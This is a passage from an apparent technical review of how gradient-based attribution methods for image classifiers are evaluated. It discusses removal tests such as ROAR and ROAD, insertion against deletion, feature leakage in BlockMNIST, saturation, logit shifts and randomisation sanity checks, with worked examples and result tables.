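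The columns for keeping, where higher is better, do not support that conclusion. On Birdsnap, the gradient's top tenth of pixels beats a random tenth by 20 points, and on both datasets it beats the top tenth chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues gave this test less weight because most methods scored within a narrow range, which is a fair description of ImageNet but not of Birdsnap.

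The sign of the scores probably explains why the gradient does well on one test and badly on the other. ROAR ranked the raw scores, so removing the top 90 per cent left the tenth of the pixels with the most negative gradients, which are some of the largest in absolute size. A network trained on those pixels did about as well as one trained on the most positive tenth (66.75 against 67.63 on ImageNet), and both beat a random tenth. Informative pixels seem to lie at both ends of the gradient's ranking, but the removal test deleted only one end. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that the ranking depended only on size, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Sign does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

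### What retraining changes

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from removing pixels at random. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.5 per cent, yet a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network could not use it. Its drop in accuracy therefore reveals little about which pixels it relied on in intact photographs.

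Retraining has its own cost, which shows up in the toy example that Hooker and colleagues used to support it. They generated 16 features from a signal $z$ and two kinds of noise, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features, which they considered the correct result for a bad ranking.

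But the 12 features are suppressors, like the noise reading in $x_1 - x_2$. With plenty of data, the least-squares coefficient of feature $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{a \cdot d}{d \cdot d + 0.01}.$$

This is generally nonzero even where $a_i = 0$, because the model uses those features to cancel the noise $\eta$. Deleting them breaks the cancellation, so the fall in accuracy without retraining reflects the model's actual use of them. The retrained model recovers by using the four remaining features to cancel the noise. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the task can be done without the 12 features, but its result is wrong as a measure of whether the original model used them.

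Zhou and colleagues make the related objection that ROAR can reject a correct attribution when features are redundant. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, but $x_2$ would have worked equally well. After $x_1$ is removed, a retrained model uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution to $x_1$ fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge redundancy and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant features are gone. This shows that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

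### Insertion against deletion

Most removal tests skip retraining because it takes a lot of computation. *EvalAttAI*, by Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), computed deletion and insertion curves for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Deletion ranked Integrated Gradients first of six methods, the plain gradient fifth and Grad-CAM last. Insertion ranked Grad-CAM first, the plain gradient second and Integrated Gradients last. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.83. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the unfamiliar images that both tests create.

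That is a plausible cause, but insertion and deletion can conflict without it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR function, which outputs 1 if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing one changes nothing, and then removing the other takes the output to 0. The input removed first therefore appears to have no effect, although the two together produce the entire output.

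Adding a third feature turns this blind spot into a reversal. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$, where all three features equal 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Order of importance | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 |

The first order scores better on deletion, and the second scores better on insertion. A tester must remove both interchangeable features to destroy the output but needs to restore only one to rebuild it, after which $x_3$ adds more than the duplicate. The function is well defined on every input, so unfamiliar data don't cause this disagreement. Photographs contain a lot of duplicated evidence, so the two curves should still conflict somewhat even if testers find better ways to delete pixels.

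Some researchers combine the two curves into one score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the deletion and insertion results agreed.

### The shape of the hole

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that metrics also disagree because the position of the deleted pixels can reveal the answer, a problem that retraining makes worse. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and the tester paints it grey. A retrained network can then use the position of the grey patch to get the answer, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution scores badly.

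They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side governs the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third could offset the second, but it vanishes when the mask can be read off the altered image, as with a uniform grey fill. To see how much information the masks carry, Rong and colleagues trained networks on them without any pixel values. The best reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

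Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the deleted pixels hard to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where deleted pixels are next to each other, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

The next table shows how well different versions of the test agree on the ranking of eight methods, all variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation (a modified gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network). Removing pixels from least to most relevant produces the same images as an insertion curve, in reverse order, so the first two rows compare deletion with insertion.

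| Rank correlation between | Fixed fill | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Changing the fill turns no agreement into moderate or strong agreement. The remaining gap between 0.6 and 1 is unsurprising, since an attribution can be better at finding relevant pixels than irrelevant ones. The change also makes retraining largely unnecessary, which cuts computing time by about 99 per cent. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, the one averaged by SmoothGrad went from worst under deletion with a fixed fill to best, ahead of the squared and variance forms that had done best in ROAR. The eight methods tested did not include the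 plain gradient, so the experiment does not show where ROAD would rank it.

ROAD does not remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted 90 per cent of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, using masks that did not depend on any model. After retraining, accuracy was 61.95 per cent when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 5.33 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a scattered mask leaves samples from every part of the image, while a block removes whole parts of the bird.

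They then blurred attribution maps before the test. Gaussian blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. It can make a noisy map easier to use, so the improvement may be partly real, but the random rectangles show that shape alone can produce a very good score. Shape may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to delete whole objects, whereas the basic methods deleted pixels spread across the image.

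### Unfamiliar inputs in a network built by hand

With a trained network, nobody can tell how much of a removal score comes from unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues could measure this in AttributionLab because they set the weights of their colour-counting network themselves. One version of the network ignores any colour outside its predetermined list. The other has extra channels that switch on for unfamiliar colours and feed into the count through random connections, which imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs.

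They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the known answer and by three removal metrics. One of these metrics, Sensitivity-N, checks whether the scores of a group of features add up to the change in output when the group is removed. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the known answer.

| Metric | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
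| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every metric worse and left insertion with no relation to the truth. Insertion may have worsened most because it starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced. The size of the effect depends on how erratic Zhang and colleagues chose to make the network, so that size does not carry over to trained networks. The middle column is in some ways more troubling, because insertion scored only 0.42 there even though strange colours had no effect.

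### A metric that adds the attribution to the image

Nielsen and colleagues respond to the contradiction between insertion and deletion by deleting nothing. Their metric, also called EvalAttAI, repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map $\phi$ to the image:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,\phi.$$

The faster accuracy falls as pixels are deleted, the more faithful the attribution. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10: the standard ResNet-18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which tracks uncertainty in its weights. SmoothGrad came first on the standard network, followed by the plain gradient, which came first on the other two. They recommend the plain gradient as the primary method.

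The metric favours sensitivity by design. For a small step $\varepsilon$, the change in the output is approximately

$$f(x + \varepsilon\phi) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\, G \cdot \phi,$$

where $G$ is the gradient. Among all maps of a given length, the one that maximises the size of this product is a multiple of $G$ itself. In the example $f = 3a + b$, a step of length 1 along the plain gradient $(3, 1)$ moves the output by about 3.16, while a step of the same length along gradient × input, $(0.3, 2)$, moves it by about 1.43. Following the gradient is also the standard recipe for an adversarial attack. The gradient's win is thus little more independent than its perfect score in *OpenXAI*. Nielsen and colleagues had themselves expected it to win, on the grounds that it works directly on the trained model.

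The formula does not fix the length of $\phi$, so doubling every score doubles the disturbance to the image without changing the pixel ranking. The sign of $\phi$ also matters, because a small step along the gradient of the correct class's score raises that score. For accuracy to fall, the maps must have followed the gradient of the training loss or had their signs reversed or dropped, unless the steps were too large for the gradient to predict the change in score. The metric avoids grey holes, which is an advantage for testing sensitivity, but it cannot show whether the plain gradient is a better explanation than a list of contributions.

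### Deleting one patch from a network that expects it

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep deletion but fine-tune the network first. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune on a mixture in which half the images have one random patch blanked out. The test then blanks out one patch at a time and records the drop in the score for the correct class. An attribution method's grade is the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the summed attribution in each patch. Because of the fine-tuning, the test images resemble the training images. The position of the blank patch is random, so it is unrelated to the class, and all methods explain the same network.

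As intended, fine-tuning made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to blanked-out patches. With the most damaging patch blanked out, its accuracy was 42 per cent before fine-tuning and 54 per cent after, while accuracy on intact images stayed at about 76 to 77 per cent. The two versions also gave similar outputs, so the fine-tuned network is a reasonable substitute for the original.

The table compares this score with two older tests on ImageNet. Higher is better throughout.

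| Method | Incremental deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient × input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |

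SmoothGrad-Squared ranks second under incremental deletion but fifth on the new score. Taking absolute values improves the score of Integrated Gradients when the test deletes most of the image but lowers it when the test deletes only one patch. Hesse and colleagues suggest that an attribution's sign predicts the effect of a small deletion but loses its meaning after many deletions. When they recomputed the attributions after every step of incremental deletion, the signed versions of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients performed best. This fits the reading of ROAR in which the signed ranking was at fault.

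The comparison between sensitivity and contribution is less clear-cut in a deep network than on a linear function. Setting a patch to zero tests contribution, and on the fine-tuned network Integrated Gradients beats the absolute gradient, but gradient × input does not. Gradient × input extrapolates from the slope at the original image to zero, and that extrapolation evidently fails in a deep network.

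The OR function remains a problem. If either of two patches is enough to identify a bird, blanking out one causes no drop, so both count as irrelevant in the test. Hesse and colleagues concede that their score ignores combinations of patches and defend this as a necessary simplification. The patches are also coarse, but with 64 of them instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well.

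### Grading explanations that explain nothing

A removal test should at least give a poor rank to maps that ignore the network. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested three such dummies (random scores, an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the centre of the image) alongside nine real methods, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies consistently badly. On ResNet-50 networks, the deletion curve and a version of it that removes patches ranked random scores well. Another metric, which measures whether the output rises steadily as pixels return, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

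ROAR's results help explain the random map's success. Scattered deletions reduced a network that had not been retrained to 0.5 per cent accuracy, so a map that scatters its top pixels can produce a steep deletion curve without locating the important ones. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient methods usually outperform others on such metrics because their maps are sparse and grainy. Retraining reverses this advantage, because scattered deletions then do little harm compared with the removal of large blocks. The graininess of a gradient map can therefore raise its score in one removal test and lower it in another, whether or not the map has found the right pixels.

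The ranking also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Stassin and colleagues ran each metric with black, white, random and uniform replacement values and compared the resulting rankings of methods. For the deletion curve, the correlation between rankings from two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, although for the patch version it stayed above 0.85. They recommend reporting results for several replacement values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) reports that these metrics can be statistically unreliable for individual images, so even a ranking that holds on average may not identify the best explanation of a particular photograph.

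## A digit beside a blank square: when the gradient itself is at fault

Removal tests have enough defects that the gradient's low scores on them prove little, but the gradient may still deserve those scores. Most uses of the plain gradient assume that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* and concluded that ordinary networks can grossly violate it.

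### The digit and the null block

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block is a square with lines through it that looks the same for both classes, so it carries no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network on these images. Both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradients of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, and the gradients of the resulting networks highlighted only the digit.

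Their explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient for one image also shows where useful features occur in other images. A network that must find a digit in either position has to respond to digit-like strokes in both. To check this, they built a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block.

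Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified model. Each input has $d$ blocks, and only blocks in the first half can carry a signal. In each example, one randomly chosen block from that half contains the label multiplied by a fixed pattern, and every block contains slight noise. The model is a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They showed that one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient of the same nonzero size on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. The gradient therefore excludes the blocks that never carry a signal but doesn't show which block carried it in a given example.

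The simplest case has ten features, each a single number, and no noise. One of the first five is 1 or −1, matching the class, and the other nine are 0. The function $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every example correctly. If $x_2 = 1$ is the signal, the gradient gives $x_3$ the same score as $x_2$. These equal scores correctly measure sensitivity, since adding 0.1 to either feature raises the output by 0.1, but they are wrong as a measure of contribution, since the output came entirely from $x_2$. Gradient × input corrects this by multiplying each feature's gradient by its value, which gives $x_3$ a score of 0.

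That correction can't be applied to BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LRP, guided backpropagation and occlusion all highlighted the null block too. Occlusion uses no gradient, so its result suggests that the networks' scores do respond to the null block, though too weakly to change the predicted class. Leakage is therefore poor evidence that the gradient misrepresents the network. Shah and colleagues accept that the highlighting seems natural in hindsight, because it shows which changes would matter. They object that users will think the square itself mattered, which is a fair objection to showing people gradient maps without explanation.

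### Large gradients against small ones

For real images, Shah and colleagues adapted the remove-and-retrain test. Their version, DiffROAR, keeps either the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients or the $k$ per cent with the smallest, and sets the rest to zero. It then trains a new network on each version of the dataset and compares their accuracies:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept}).$$

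A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new network than those with the largest.

Scores for ordinary networks varied with the dataset. They were positive for a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one trained on pictures of clothing. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever $k$ was below 40 per cent. Three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at $k = 20$ per cent, and adversarial training raised these scores to roughly 15.

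The negative scores are the strongest evidence against the gradient in these experiments. Redundant pixels could explain a score near zero, but they do not obviously explain why the pixels with small gradients do better. The shape of the mask might explain that. Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of filler cannot affect the comparison because every image gets the same treatment, and they found the same results with random noise in place of zeros. But the positions of the deleted pixels still differ from image to image, and Rong and colleagues showed that a retrained network can predict the class from such positions. DiffROAR also assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues call its main limitation.

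### A function that has gone flat

Saturation is a simpler problem and needs no experiment. Take the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0, the contribution is $f(2) - f(0) = 1$, so the feature accounts for the entire output. Integrated Gradients finds it, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second:

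$$(2 - 0) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

Gradient × input gives zero attribution, since $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad gives a little. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

Adding a second feature turns this into a wrong ranking. If the output is $f(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$ at the point $(2, 1)$, the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$ and the contributions are $(1, 0.1)$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, although deleting $x_1$ would remove 1 of the total 1.1. Sarpong and Commey list an axiom requiring a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction. The gradient violates this axiom, though its zero correctly describes small changes at $x_1 = 2$. A zero gradient is therefore not evidence that a feature was irrelevant to the output.

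### Adding the same function to every class

A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ to probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels:

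$$\frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^g e^{z_i}}{e^g \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Suppose a classifier has two logits, $z_1 = 3a + b$ and $z_2 = 0$. The gradient of $z_1$ is $(3, 1)$, so $a$ ranks first. Adding $10b$ to both logits gives $z_1 = 3a + 11b$ and $z_2 = 10b$. The gradient of $z_1$ is now $(3, 11)$ and $b$ ranks first, but the classifier's probabilities are unchanged for every input.

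*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

The argument shows that a logit's gradient can contain information irrelevant to the classification, not that the gradient is wrong about the logit. The argument applies equally to other methods. At $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the contributions to $z_1$ change from $(0.3, 2)$ to $(0.3, 22)$. A removal test that records the change in the logit is affected too, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead. The problem is the choice of output, and explaining the difference between two logits would avoid it, because $g$ cancels there too.

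Explaining the probability also has drawbacks. When the network is very confident, the gradient of the softmax is close to zero, so small irregularities can dominate the map. This may be why *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods localised better when they explained logits. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10.

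### Why linear benchmarks miss both faults

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so a feature that matters never gets a zero gradient. The logistic regression in *OpenXAI* does flatten out, but the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks every feature's gradient in the same proportion. When the weighted sum is 10, this factor is only about 0.00005, yet the gradient still scores 1.

The logit shift goes undetected for another reason. A two-class logistic regression has a single weighted sum, which its probabilities determine completely, so it can't be shifted without changing those probabilities. A linear classifier with one logit per class can be shifted, as the example with $10b$ shows, but the coefficients of $z_1$ change from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 11)$ along with the gradient. A benchmark that used these coefficients as the correct attribution would give the gradient a perfect score both before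 and after the shift.

### Scrambling the weights

The best-known evidence in the gradient's favour comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. In their model-randomisation test, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. The networks included an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages.

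The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures, but they barely changed even when every weight was random, and the same was true of its combination with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which looks plausible on any photograph but uses no network. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels. The gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still assigned positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

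For Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and rank correlations between absolute scores stayed high. The rank correlation between signed scores, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Much of the remaining similarity comes from the input, because multiplying a photograph by random numbers leaves its bright and dark areas recognisable.

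Researchers had already disagreed about the signs. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. In reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) found that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs.

Later critics questioned the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that results depend on the task. They built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. They saw no reason to prefer either method based on the test. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, added that the outcome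 depends on how the tester randomises the weights. In their image experiments, though, every method that leaves the gradient unmodified during backpropagation responded to randomisation.

The most serious criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common way to compare two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which multiplies a term for their average brightness by

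$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which is an excellent result on this test. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient's low similarity may come partly from its graininess.

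Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a layer is randomised. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past the randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to stay influential. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least five times as active as the other, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 6 per cent chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights.

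Binder and colleagues replaced highly ranked patches with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Blurring changes an image most where it has edges and texture, so this test may favour maps that look like edge detectors. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is an imperfect criterion too.

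They recommend using randomisation only as a pass/fail check, which the gradient still passes. Guided backpropagation's failure on Inception v3 remains informative, since noise cannot explain why a map stays the same after randomisation. The gradient's pass shows only that its map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong block in BlockMNIST.

### The same formula on differently trained networks

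Most comparisons hold the network fixed and vary the attribution method. Two recent papers do the reverse and find that the gradient's scores can change considerably.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute much of the graininess to ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$ that most image networks apply to their neurons. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They trained otherwise identical networks with a rounded version,

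$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They measured complexity by expected frequency, a summary of how much fine detail a map contains.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the plain gradient's expected frequency (in units of one ten-thousandth) was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with the rounded function at $\beta = 0.9$. SmoothGrad reduced the ReLU network's figure only to 0.286, so replacing ReLU smoothed the map more than averaging over noisy inputs did.

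Mehrpanah and colleagues measure faithfulness by the "explanation gap", the difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoother function that a method implicitly explains. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, just as it scores 1 by definition in *OpenXAI*. They estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency, which was 0.104 for SmoothGrad on the ReLU network and 0.005 on the rounded one. This estimate ignores location, since shifting a map to the opposite side of the image would leave its frequencies unchanged.

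*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table gives the paper's results for the plain gradient. The Gini index rises as the attribution becomes concentrated in fewer pixels. Lower scores are better for relative output stability, and higher scores are better for the ROAD removal test.

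| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Imagenette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
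| Imagenette, ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Training had a large effect on concentration for CIFAR-10 and a small one for Imagenette. Adversarial training worsened output stability on both datasets, but it made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the input. The two kinds of stability metric can thus give opposite results for the same change in training.

Better training changed the removal scores less than switching attribution methods does. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Integrated Gradients had a ROAD score of 0.42, well above the plain gradient's best of 0.24. Even with better training, the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity, did not match Integrated Gradients, which measures contribution, on this pixel-deletion test.

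Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. The networks whose maps inspired more trust were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on both datasets.

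### Is the score about the method or the network?

The formula for the gradient is the same before and after retraining, so any improvement must come from the network. Shah and colleagues trained a network on the ten-feature example to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every feature, and its gradient singled out the signal. The simple sum $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ cannot withstand such changes, because five of them add up to 1.75, enough to reverse an output of 1. The robust network had to compute something else, presumably a function that ignores small values and so has no slope at the empty features. Each gradient can correctly describe its own network, even though both networks classify the original data equally well.

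BlockMNIST also suggests that the problem lies in the network rather than the gradient formula. After adversarial training, the other attribution methods, including occlusion, stopped highlighting the null block too. If the gradient formula had been the problem, methods that do not use it should not have highlighted the null block even before that training.

The gradient is still partly at fault. Saturation makes it a bad measure of contribution on any network with plateaus, and retraining doesn't change what a derivative measures. But when training improves a score for concentration, stability or leakage, that score depends on both the method and the network. Cleaner maps from a replacement network don't help someone who has to explain the one already in use.

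An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret suggests that removal tests can also reward something outside that combination. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One was ordinary, one had a penalty on large gradients, one had a training term meant to make the logits a better model of the image distribution, and one had a term meant to make them a worse model of it. They used each version's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, deleted those pixels, and always measured accuracy on the ordinary network. That network kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen with gradients from the penalized version, or from the version that modelled the images better, than when they were chosen with its own.

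Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the borrowed gradients explain the ordinary network better. A less favorable interpretation is that these gradients locate the object in the photograph better, which helps any competent classifier stay accurate when the background is removed. The test cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, because maps produced by another network scored higher on it.

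## Four explanation methods on CIFAR-10: are the metrics reliable?

If a removal test scores another network's gradients highest, the test itself needs checking. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues used methods from psychology, where researchers distinguish a test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable but not valid. Tomsett and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they could not check a metric's validity, but they could check its reliability, and an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

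### The maps and the metrics

The experiment used four methods to explain a convolutional network's predictions for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network had been trained to 86 per cent accuracy. The methods were the plain gradient (the largest absolute value across a pixel's three colour channels), gradient × input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP but gives only positive scores. An edge detector served as a baseline.

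Two of the three metrics delete pixels cumulatively, up to $L = 100$ of the 1,024 in an image, and average the fall in the predicted class's probability:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions. With the most relevant pixels first, a large fall is good. With the least relevant first, a small fall is good. The single-pixel metric instead replaces one pixel, restores it, and moves on to the next. Its score is the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the falls they cause. To save computing time, the experiment used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

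Each metric replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour in one run and with random colours in another. Under most-relevant-first deletion with the average colour, gradient × input scored best, and the plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition. With random colours, DeepSHAP scored best, and the plain gradient beat deep Taylor decomposition. Least-relevant-first deletion reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient × input last. On the single-pixel metric, every method's average score was close to zero.

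### How an edge detector can win

An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour. It does well when the lowest-scoring pixels are replaced first, because replacing part of a plain sky with the average colour removes little information and the probability barely falls. It does badly when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced first, partly because painting over an edge in a single colour changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colours break edges up better, and the edge detector did better with them.

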